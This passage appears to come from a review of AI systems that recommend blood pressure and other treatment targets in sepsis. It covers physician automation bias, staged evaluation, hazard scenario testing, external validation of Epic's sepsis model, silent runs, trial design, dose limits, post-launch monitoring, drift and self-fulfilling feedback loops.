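To find out how they managed this, Sivaraman and colleagues laid the treatments out on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A treatment counted as adjacent if it differed from the recommended one by one step in one direction. For example, no fluid and two vasopressors was adjacent to a recommendation of no fluid and one vasopressor.

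When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent treatment in 38.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25.5 per cent for unaided physicians on the same cases. When it was good, they did so in 21.3 per cent of cases, compared with 48.7 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase with poor recommendations was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the decrease with good ones. Physicians tended to accept the recommended fluid and change the vasopressor. For the 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, the share who would give no fluid and add a vasopressor rose by 18 percentage points.

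The researchers call this advice adaptation. They suggest that disagreeing with a recommendation prompts doctors to reassess the patient, and some participants described this. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But only seven participants mentioned rethinking the case, and the researchers planned the grid analysis after collecting the data.

Adaptation also helps only if a good treatment lies close to the bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were much more likely to be optimal than more distant ones (odds ratio 48, interval 14 to 173), so a partial move towards the advice often landed on a good treatment. There were only six cases, however, and this pattern may be an accident of how they were selected. If the advice is wrong in a different direction, moving partway towards it makes the decision worse.

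### Where physicians still followed bad advice

The same experiment showed clear signs of automation bias. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

Physicians were more likely to choose poor treatments when the system listed them as options to consider. They chose one 17.8 per cent of the time with the list and 1.8 per cent without it. When the system wrongly listed good treatments as options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing one fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. Several participants were confused when the system presented conflicting options with similar confidence.

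Doctors have done worse in some experiments on diagnosis. Nagendran and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Micocci and colleagues in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another 2021 study, by Gaube and colleagues, poor advice on X-rays misled even specialists, although they rejected it more often than other doctors did. Sivaraman and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI Literacy*, as evidence that clinicians often use AI poorly. Its participants had been taught about AI, so such teaching is probably not enough to prevent this.

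### From doses to targets

Some of these findings probably also apply to target advice. A number on a screen is likely to influence a doctor whether it is a dose or a pressure, and explanations are unlikely to be a better safeguard for one than the other. Doctors also seem likely to accept target advice only in part. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia would have ordered at least 65 mmHg, but orders 70 after seeing a recommendation of 80. The influence score is (70 − 65) / (80 − 65), or about 0.33. If 80 was wrong, the doctor has avoided two thirds of the error, but if it was right, the patient misses most of the benefit.

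The 83 per cent rejection rate is less likely to carry over to advice about targets, because a wrong target may be harder to spot than a wrong dose. The unsafe doses in the simulated unit were far outside normal practice. A recommended MAP of 110 mmHg would stand out in the same way, but 75 to 80 mmHg would not, since many consultants already accept a higher target for patients with chronic high blood pressure. Too high a dose makes the pressure on the monitor overshoot within minutes, whereas with too high a target the pressure rises to the ordered level and the treatment appears to be working. Any harm may appear days later as kidney failure or death, both of which sepsis can cause by itself. This is an inference from how targets work, because the London and Pittsburgh experiments did not test target advice.

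Doctors may judge targets better than hourly doses because they set targets every day. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that many participants in the simulated unit said prescribing hourly doses was unusual for them. A rising noradrenaline dose can also alert clinicians that a target may be too high, if they treat the rise as a warning.

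In COGiTATE, clinicians followed 90 per cent of the recommended targets, but they had agreed to test the method. The trial therefore shows that clinicians will accept computed targets, but not whether they can identify bad ones.

The ability to tell good targets from bad ones makes a large difference. In the example with 80 per cent accuracy, wrong recommendations of the higher target cause 26.4 deaths per 1,000 patients and right ones prevent 20. If doctors refused 83 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 29 per cent of the right ones, as with the simulated doses, and gave those patients the lower target, the result would be

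26.4 × 0.17 − 20 × 0.71 ≈ −10,

or about ten fewer deaths per 1,000. If they refused 29 per cent of both because they couldn't tell them apart, there would still be about five extra deaths per 1,000. In this example, doctors' judgement makes a harmful system useful only if they can recognise its mistakes.

### What a doctor needs to make a real decision

Doctors need time to disagree with a recommendation. In the computer-based experiments, they spent between about 80 and 110 seconds on a typical case, with no other tasks to do. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), researchers joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. The teams usually reviewed 5 to 10 patients in about two hours, or 12 to 24 minutes per patient, including reports and proposals from nurses and trainees and the discussion. That could be enough time for one careful decision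 about a blood pressure target. A system that changes its recommendation every hour would require that decision up to 24 times a day for each patient, mostly outside rounds, when one doctor may be covering the whole unit. Doctors would probably accept many of those recommendations quickly.

The doctor also has to know something the system doesn't. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the case descriptions included findings from physical examinations and scans, which the model did not use. This may be one reason physicians could improve on its advice. In their comments, 22 participants said that such details, such as how much fluid a patient was carrying, would help determine the decision, and ten wanted to know which features the AI had used. A doctor who doesn't know whether a system has taken the woman's chronic high blood pressure into account can't tell whether to raise its target, because if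 the system has already adjusted for her condition, raising the target further counts it twice.

Clinicians also need the authority to refuse advice. In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. This had no effect 36 out of 38 times, but two junior physicians gave way and let the unsafe advice go ahead. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time and senior ones 28 per cent. Festor and colleagues conclude that juniors should perhaps use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague. Nurses working with a target recommender need similar authority, because they will usually be the first to see that reaching 80 mmHg takes five times as much noradrenaline as reaching 65. They must be able to pause and call the doctor instead of continuing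 to raise the dose.

Finally, doctors need to find out how their past decisions turned out. None of the experiments gave them this feedback, because each case ended with the prescription. A doctor who accepts a target of 80 mmHg and later hears that the patient died can't tell whether the target contributed. Even a difference in mortality as large as the one in OPTPRESS would take about 300 comparable patients at each target to detect with 80 per cent probability. Individual doctors are therefore unlikely to learn from their own patients when to distrust a recommended target.

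## Testing before a system may influence care

Doctors don't reliably spot a bad target, so developers have to find a system's faults before it influences treatment. They can test it in stages, starting with old records and ending with a randomised trial. Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one missed, such as a blood result that arrives too late or advice that doctors ignore.

### The evidence ladder

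*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the evidence for such systems into six levels. Higher levels depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. The table applies Zhao's levels to a target recommender and adds an example, for each level, of a finding that should stop developers from moving to the next level.

| Level | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
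| Formulation | Can clinicians order and hold these targets, and does the reward reflect what matters to patients? | Staff can't keep patients within the recommended bands |
| Identification | Do the records contain comparable patients at each target, and the reasons for their treatment? | Hardly any similar patients had the recommended pressure |
| Estimation | Is the estimated outcome better than under usual care or a simple rule? | Different estimation methods disagree |
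| Stress testing | Does the estimate hold in subgroups, in other hospitals and with other rewards? | A small change in the reward changes many recommendations |
| Prospective study | Do patients do better when clinicians use the system? | Patients do worse, or doctors accept dangerous targets |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last in routine use? | Outcomes worsen after a change in patients or practice |

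Zhao calls the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Zhao's narrative review doesn't count how many systems have reached each level, but Frost and colleagues' count of studies that used only records is consistent with that description. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, found little testing in other hospitals or on new patients, and nothing that supported routine use.

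Weng and colleagues took their glucose system only as far as estimation. STRIVE-MAP's developers repeated their analysis on Austrian patients, which is part of stress testing. The same levels apply to the oxygen model, although it wasn't developed with reinforcement learning. It has reached a prospective study, the EXPRESS trial.

### Dangerous scenarios

Before showing a system to any doctor, developers can list situations in which certain advice would clearly be dangerous and count how often the system gives that advice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They followed a safety-engineering method in which developers define the hazards, turn them into software requirements, and then test and revise the software against those requirements.

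Clinical experts helped define four hazards, one for too little and one for too much of each treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. The last column shows the clinicians' decisions in the MIMIC-III records.

| Hazard | Patients at risk | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
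|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Too little fluid | MAP of 55 mmHg or less and CVP of 5 mmHg or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Too much fluid | MAP of at least 75 mmHg, CVP of at least 15 mmHg and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

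The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians for three of the hazards. The difference for the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079.

These figures are not clinicians' error rates. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with normal lactate, less organ failure and no sedation, so many probably judged that the patient was tolerating it. The data also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Discussing their simulated unit, Festor and colleagues later acknowledged that any definition of unsafe treatment in sepsis is open to dispute because nobody knows the right dose. Scenario tests are therefore most useful for advice that nearly all clinicians would refuse.

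Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a decision in the training data met one of the four definitions of an unsafe decision. The retrained system made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12 per cent fewer than the number of unsafe decisions the clinicians made. But this was only 1,150 fewer than the original AI Clinician made, so about 94 per cent of the unsafe recommendations remained.

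The size of the penalty may partly explain this. If survival still earned 100 points and death lost 100, a 30-point penalty equaled a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, ignoring the discount for time. The program would accept the penalty whenever it estimated a larger gain than that, and such estimates can be wrong. Zhao recommends against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as penalties, because a large enough estimated gain can outweigh them. A separate rule can block the recommendation regardless of the estimated gain.

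Festor and colleagues conclude that the safer version performed about as well as the original. On a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, they estimated its value at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. A value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient with sepsis survived, which isn't believable, so these estimates are poor evidence of how much the added safety reduced performance.

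### Scenarios for a target

All four definitions refer to a dose, so none of them works for a target recommender. The following scenarios are possible equivalents with illustrative thresholds. A panel of clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Situation | Unsafe output | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bleeding, no brain injury | MAP target above 65 mmHg | Faster blood loss, partly hidden by the vasopressor |
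| Brain injury with an intracranial pressure of 25 mmHg | MAP target below 85 mmHg | Perfusion pressure in the brain below 60 mmHg |
| Noradrenaline above 0.5 micrograms/kg/min and rising | A higher MAP target than before | Escalating drug treatment |
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL in the past six hours | A lower glucose target | Another episode of low glucose |
| Arterial line reads 40 mmHg, arm cuff reads 70 | Any new MAP target | Treatment based on a false reading |

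Suppose the woman with pneumonia starts to bleed from a stomach ulcer, and the system recommends a target of 75 to 80 mmHg because of her chronic high blood pressure. The nurse raises the noradrenaline dose, and the monitor soon shows 76. The higher pressure may make the ulcer bleed faster, while the drug narrows her blood vessels and keeps the reading up as she loses blood. Her haemoglobin, the usual blood test for bleeding, may not fall for hours, because her remaining blood stays just as concentrated until fluid dilutes it.

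To test whether the system accounts for bleeding, developers can take a patient's record at a given time and make a copy with signs of bleeding added, such as a faster heart rate, a blood transfusion and a falling haemoglobin. If the system recommends the same blood pressure target for both, such as 75 to 80 mmHg, it can't take bleeding into account. The developers then have to add the missing information or block recommendations for patients who are bleeding.

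Testing for dose escalation takes a longer test, because developers can't tell from a single recommended target what dose will be needed to reach it. They could run the system on simulated patients with strong and weak responses to noradrenaline, and check whether it lowers or withdraws the target when the dose rises.

A system that passes every scenario may still fail in a situation the scenarios leave out. Festor and colleagues name several hazards they had not covered, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure.

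### Testing at a new hospital

A system can also pass every test where it was built and fail elsewhere. The best-known example in sepsis is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts risk but does not recommend treatment. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent validation found that the model identified 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and that only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

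Results also varied widely between hospitals. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. One likely cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors' own judgment.

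In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital group can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table shows the score at which an alert would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each health system.

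| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the first at all four sites, where the first version's AUROC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But an alert threshold set at one site still doesn't transfer to another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and nobody would have known without a local test. Wong and colleagues excluded between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100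 organisations still used the first.

ICT&health reports a similar finding from the Netherlands. Roy van Mierlo, a doctoral researcher in Eindhoven, found that an American prediction model could not simply be used in Dutch intensive care units, partly because American hospitals do some blood tests more often. A target recommender that matches patients on recent lactate would have the same problem, since a Dutch patient's last result might be much older.

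A hospital's own testing can show less about a recommended target than about a prediction. Wong and colleagues could check every sepsis prediction against whether the patient developed sepsis, but nothing that happens to a patient later shows whether a different target would have been better. A hospital adopting the system can still check that the inputs arrive in the right units, that enough similar past patients exist, and that the recommended targets are not wildly different from those at other hospitals. If the system fails any of these checks, the hospital shouldn't switch it on.

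### The silent run

In a silent run, the system works on live patient data but the treating team doesn't see its output. Between March and August 2024, the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts ran the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model this way. The software stored a score every 15 minutes for every adult patient, over 198,494 hospital visits (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

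The run revealed weaknesses that a single overall figure would not have shown. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole visits, the AUROC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test. It also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three accepted definitions of sepsis.

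For a target recommender, developers would record every recommended target alongside the target the doctor ordered, the pressure the patient reached, the drugs and doses, and the outcome. They could then count missing inputs, delays, dangerous scenarios, and changes of target not explained by a change in the patient. They should set limits for these before the test run starts, because it is tempting to excuse problems after seeing the results.

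Overall agreement with doctors is easy to misread because it can be much higher than agreement on the sickest patients, for whom the advice matters most. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that its sepsis system agreed with clinicians more often in mild cases than in severe ones. If a system agrees with doctors for 70 per cent of 800 stable patients and 20 per cent of 200 patients in shock, overall agreement is still 60 per cent.

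A silent run also can't show what happens once staff act on the advice. During the run, the woman's data at three o'clock reflect the pressure her own doctors chose at two. In use, they would reflect the system's target, so the system would be advising on patients whose treatment it had already influenced. Zhao therefore treats how far a system's advice differs from current practice as a measure of how much remains untested. By that measure, a great deal about STRIVE-MAP remains untested, because its advice usually differed from practice.

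### AI Clinician XP1 and XP2

Researchers at Imperial College London planned a silent run and then a live study of the AI Clinician in two London hospital trusts. The silent run, XP1, was registered as *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*. The treating doctors did not see the system's recommendations. Other experienced intensive care doctors, the evaluators, reviewed the cases in the background.

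Each evaluator first entered the fluid and vasopressor doses they would give. They then saw the AI Clinician's doses, rated them on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high", and entered their own doses again. Comparing the two sets of doses shows how much the advice changes an experienced doctor's decisions, without affecting the patient. The study, which had a planned enrolment of only 15, also recorded how often essential data were available and how often the software froze or responded late.

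Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the plan for the live study, in which the system would run on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units. This time the doctors using it would be treating the patients. After each recommendation, they would say whether the dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. Nurses would not take part until later studies.

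XP2 had a planned enrolment of 64 and no comparison group. It could show whether the system works reliably in a busy unit and whether doctors find the doses acceptable, but not whether patients benefit. Even if all 64 were patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could be nearly 5 per cent.

The XP2 plan describes XP1 as finished. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated the study's registry entry on its planned start date. The registry now lists the status of both studies as "unknown", a label for studies whose planned end date has passed without an update. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either.

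A similar live study of targets would need different questions. Doctors could enter their own target before seeing the system's, then choose a final target and state the highest noradrenaline dose they would accept to reach it. A senior colleague should review each case as it happens, and the study should stop if doctors accept a target that the scenario tests classed as dangerous.

### Randomising a target recommender

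Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better with the system than without it. The simplest comparison is with usual care, but the software should also run for the control patients with its recommendations hidden, so that investigators know what it would have advised for each of them. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts that did this by running the same software on the control wards with the alerts hidden. AlgoDx's *Early Prediction of Sepsis (ExPRESS)*, which is unrelated to the oxygen trial with a similar name, compared visible with hidden predictions in 320 intensive care patients. It would also help to add a third group, which the EXPRESS oxygen trial lacks, with one fixed target for everybody.

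Investigators also have to decide whether to randomise patients, doctors, or units or periods of time. A doctor who sees recommendations for half of her patients may apply what she learns to the other half, which makes the groups more alike. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a trial of feedback to emergency doctors that avoided this by randomising the doctors. In intensive care, several doctors look after the same patient over a day, so it would be more practical to randomise units or periods. That requires more patients, because people treated in the same unit or period tend to have similar outcomes.

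In a trial of two fixed blood pressure targets, investigators can check that treatment differed by comparing the average pressure in each group. This doesn't work when each patient has a different target. If the system recommends 80 mmHg for one patient and 60 for another, while usual care aims for 70 in both, the average is 70 in both groups even if staff follow every recommendation. Investigators should instead measure how far each patient's pressure is from the system's recommended target, which is hidden from staff in the control group. If that distance is about the same in both groups, the trial has not tested the targets.

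**Adherence** requires the doctor to order the recommended target and the nurse to reach it. A trial should report both, because a doctor refusing a target is a different problem from a nurse being unable to hold it.

Suppose following the advice lowers mortality from 35 to 30 per cent in patients whose target it changes. If it changed every patient's target and every doctor complied, a trial would need about 1,370 patients per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. But suppose the recommendation differs from the doctor's own choice in only 60 per cent of patients, and doctors follow it in 70 per cent of those. The difference between the groups shrinks to

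5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.1 percentage points,

and the trial needs about 8,000 patients per group.

**Drug exposure.** A system that recommends individual targets raises the target, and with it the drug dose, for some patients and lowers both for others, so total drug use may not change. The trial should report doses, second drugs and fluid separately for patients whose recommended target was above the usual one and those whose target was below it.

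**Stopping rules.** A safety committee can detect harm with fewer patients if it looks separately at those with higher recommended targets. Suppose a quarter of patients get a higher target than they would otherwise have had, with 10.7 extra deaths per 100 as in OPTPRESS, and the rest are unaffected. Overall mortality then rises by about 2.7 points. If mortality is otherwise 30 per cent, the trial needs about 9,400 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. Looking separately at patients with higher recommended targets reduces the number needed to about 2,500 in the whole trial. Extra comparisons also produce more false alarms, so the committee has to set a stricter threshold for each one in advance.

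### When clinicians ignore the advice

If doctors refuse most recommendations, a trial will probably find no difference between patients treated with and without the system. That result shows that offering the system to these doctors doesn't help, but not that the targets were wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know whether offering it helps.

Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors didn't brings back the confounding that randomisation removed, because doctors have reasons for refusing. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert, as rare prospective evidence of benefit. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. But the study didn't randomise how quickly clinicians responded, so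 the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

A safer method keeps the randomised groups and divides the difference in mortality by the difference in adherence. In the example, 40 per cent of the control group had the recommended target anyway, compared with 82 per cent of the group whose doctors saw the advice. The estimated effect of the target is 2.1 / (0.82 − 0.40), or 5 percentage points, in patients whose target the advice changed. The calculation assumes that showing doctors the recommendation affects patients only by changing their target. If it also prompts doctors to reassess the patient, as Sivaraman and colleagues suggest, the estimate includes that effect.

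### Reporting guidelines

Three reporting guidelines set out what researchers should publish about such studies. DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care, such as XP2. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. Researchers who follow these guidelines describe the software, its inputs and outputs, how clinicians used it and what errors it made. A study can follow them fully and still be too small to show whether patients benefit.

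## Limits, overrides and monitoring in daily use

In daily use, no research team stands by to step in when a target recommender gives bad advice. The hospital therefore needs limits on the target and on the drug that staff give to reach it, and records that show whether treatment is getting worse. The rules of a current trial of individual blood pressure targets could serve as a model for the limits.

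### Bounds on the target and the dose

*REACT SHOCK trial protocol and analysis plan* (Panwar, Gibberd and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 1,260 patients with shock in up to 35 intensive care units in five countries. One group gets standard care, with a default MAP of 65 mmHg. In the other group, staff aim for the patient's usual MAP, which they calculate by averaging two to five readings from the three years before the illness. The trial's limits would suit a target recommended by software just as well, although the trial itself doesn't use machine learning.

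The target must lie between 55 and 95 mmHg, so a patient whose usual MAP was 104 gets a target of 95. Staff try to maintain the target for up to five days while the patient is on vasopressors. If reaching it takes more than 0.75 micrograms/kg/min of additional vasopressor (noradrenaline equivalent), the clinician may adjust the target in steps of 5 mmHg until it is acceptable. Clinicians can also do this at a lower dose if they expect no benefit or fear side effects, and they can change the target whenever the patient's condition changes.

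The woman with pneumonia in the earlier example, who responds poorly to noradrenaline, needs about 0.19 micrograms/kg/min for a MAP of 65 mmHg and 1.00 for a MAP of 80. The extra 0.81 exceeds the trial's threshold. Lowering the target one step, from 80 to 75 mmHg, nearly halves the dose, to 0.54.

The threshold prompts a decision but doesn't cap the dose, because the clinician may leave the target unchanged. It is also high, since patients with the higher target in SEPSISPAM received about 0.58 on the first day. A hospital could set a lower threshold and require the nurse to call a doctor before exceeding it.

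The protocol also defines when staff have failed to follow a target. A deviation occurs if MAP stays at least 6 mmHg above or below the target for four hours while nobody adjusts the vasopressor or records a new target. This definition would cover cases where a nurse treats the target as a minimum.

### The pilot trial

*A pilot multicenter randomized controlled trial on individualized blood pressure targets* tested the approach in two units in Australia and Ireland. The investigators enrolled 37 of a planned 50 patients and stopped early because they had secured a grant for the larger trial, not because of the results.

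| | Individual target (17 patients) | Standard target (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual MAP before the illness, median | 94 mmHg | 97 mmHg |
| MAP reached in the trial, median | 83 mmHg | 77 mmHg |
| Time on vasopressors after enrolment, median | 107 hours | 72 hours |
| Deaths by day 14 | 1 (6%) | 3 (15%) |
| Deaths by day 90 | 2 (12%) | 4 (20%) |

Patients with individual targets also received higher vasopressor doses. That group had one cardiac arrest, one case of stress-related heart muscle failure and one case of lost blood flow to the fingers or toes on both sides. None of these occurred in the standard group, which had one stroke. With so few patients, neither the deaths nor these events show which approach is safer. Four patients in the individual group had shock partly or wholly due to heart failure, while everyone in the standard group had septic shock.

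At least a quarter of the individual group had a usual MAP above 95 mmHg, so the upper bound, not their own history, set their target. The bounds exclude absurd values, but they would allow a target of 90 mmHg even for a patient who would do better at 65.

The pilot also shows why a hospital should record the pressures patients reach as well as the ordered targets. Usual pressures in the individual group were almost 30 mmHg above the standard group's default target, yet the pressures reached in the two groups differed by only 6 mmHg, because staff overshot the target in the standard group and fell short of it in the individual group. The orders alone would have greatly overstated the difference in treatment.

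### Withholding, expiry and fallback

REACT SHOCK excludes patients with fewer than two earlier blood pressure readings, because their usual pressure would be too uncertain. It also excludes patients with active bleeding, injuries to the aorta, or brain injuries that require a particular perfusion pressure. A target recommender could apply similar rules each time it updates. If a key measurement is missing, too few past patients resemble the current one, or the patient has an excluded condition, it should show no target and give the reason, so that clinicians don't mistake a guess for a well-founded recommendation.

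Recommendations should also expire, because each is based on the patient's state when it was computed. A target computed at two o'clock may be dangerous by five if the patient starts to bleed at four. The software could remove the recommendation after a few hours, or immediately after an event such as a transfusion or an operation. The doctor's order should stand until a doctor changes it, because the nurse still needs a target while the pump is running.

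The same applies if the software or its data connection fails. If the doctor had ordered 75 mmHg and the target switched automatically to 65, the nurse would reduce the noradrenaline for a reason unrelated to the patient. It is safer to keep the order, show clearly that the system has failed, and have the doctor review the target without it.

### Records of refusals

In COGiTATE, clinicians had to enter a reason when they refused a target. Such reasons can show what a system has missed. If doctors refuse 30 recommendations in a month and cite bleeding as a reason for 12 of them, the developers should check whether the system receives any data on bleeding.

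If doctors must give a reason only when they refuse a target, accepting is quicker, which could strengthen automation bias. The software could ask for one short entry either way. Refusals also reveal only the errors that doctors noticed, so senior clinicians should review a random sample of accepted targets too. For AI systems that judge the output of other clinical systems, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends sampling both accepted and rejected outputs. It also recommends supplementing any fixed set of test cases with clinician review of new cases, because a fixed set can't show how well a system works on current patients.

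*A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of an AI system in medicine. When its developers tried it, they found differences in performance between patient groups and links between a model's output and doctors' behaviour. They also found that a model that predicts whether patients will attend appointments performed worse during severe weather, which testing before launch had not shown.

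### What to measure after launch

For a blood pressure system, the log should contain the recommended target, the ordered target and the pressure the patient reached, along with drug doses, fluid and refusals. It should also include adverse events. REACT SHOCK's list includes irregular heart rhythms, poor blood flow to the heart, gut or fingers, strokes, and kidney failure that requires dialysis.

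Hospitals should break these results down by patient group. PACS-AI, a platform for running AI on medical images, reports each model's performance by age, sex, and race or ethnicity, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). For blood pressure targets, hospitals should also group patients by whether they have chronic hypertension. For oxygen targets, they should also compare results by skin colour because it affects sensor readings.

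Monitoring accuracy alone is a poor way to detect problems. For example, a hypothetical system predicts each patient's risk of death and uses the predictions to choose a MAP target, and its developers monitor the model's AUROC.

| | Before launch | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for death | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Ordered MAP target, median (mmHg) | 65 | 67 | 70 | 73 |
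| MAP reached, median (mmHg) | 72 | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| Noradrenaline in first 72 hours, median (mg) | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 13.1 |

The AUROC barely changes because it depends only on the order of patients' risks, which stays the same if higher targets raise everyone's risk by a similar proportion. Meanwhile, patients receive 31 per cent more noradrenaline. This increase of 3.1 mg is about half the difference between the two groups in OPTPRESS, where the higher target probably caused harm.

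### Drift

A system can also get worse even if its software doesn't change, because patients and treatments change. Developers call this drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when a hospital starts admitting older patients or measuring lactate more often. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. If doctors start adding vasopressin earlier, reaching 75 mmHg may take less noradrenaline and carry a different risk, even though the patients look the same in the data.

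In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. A new laboratory machine may alter the data without making the advice worse, and concept drift can reduce the quality of the advice even when the inputs show no visible change. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

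### When the advice changes the evidence

A clinical system also changes the data that people later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

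Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap between the groups is wider, even though 20 more patients die. Conversely, if a model leads doctors to rescue high-risk patients, its predictions can look worse because those patients survive.

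van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such harmful models exist even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed risks both before and after launch, it hasn't improved treatment. Either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs don't cover intensive care, where past treatment varied from patient to patient, but the general warning still applies.

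Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so these patients die without one. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts a zero per cent chance for such patients.

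A blood pressure system could reinforce its own advice in a similar way. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients like the woman with pneumonia died before launch, and the system now recommends 75 to 80 mmHg for all such patients. Of the next 100, doctors accept the target for 90, and 31 of these die. They keep the other 10 at 65 to 70, mostly because these patients are bleeding or already dying, and five die. Total deaths have risen from 30 to 36, but the new records show mortality of 34 per cent in the higher band and 50 per cent in the lower one, so a retrained system will favour the higher band even more strongly.

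If doctors recorded why they refused a recommendation, developers could adjust for bleeding or exclude dying patients. Even then, only a few patients with the lower target would be left for comparison, and that number would shrink as doctors came to trust the system.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate outcomes under each possible treatment, as target recommenders try to do. This avoids the mistake of taking a high risk of death as a reason for or against a treatment. But if such a model learns from patient records, each round of its own advice adds another influence on the treatments recorded, and developers have to account for it.

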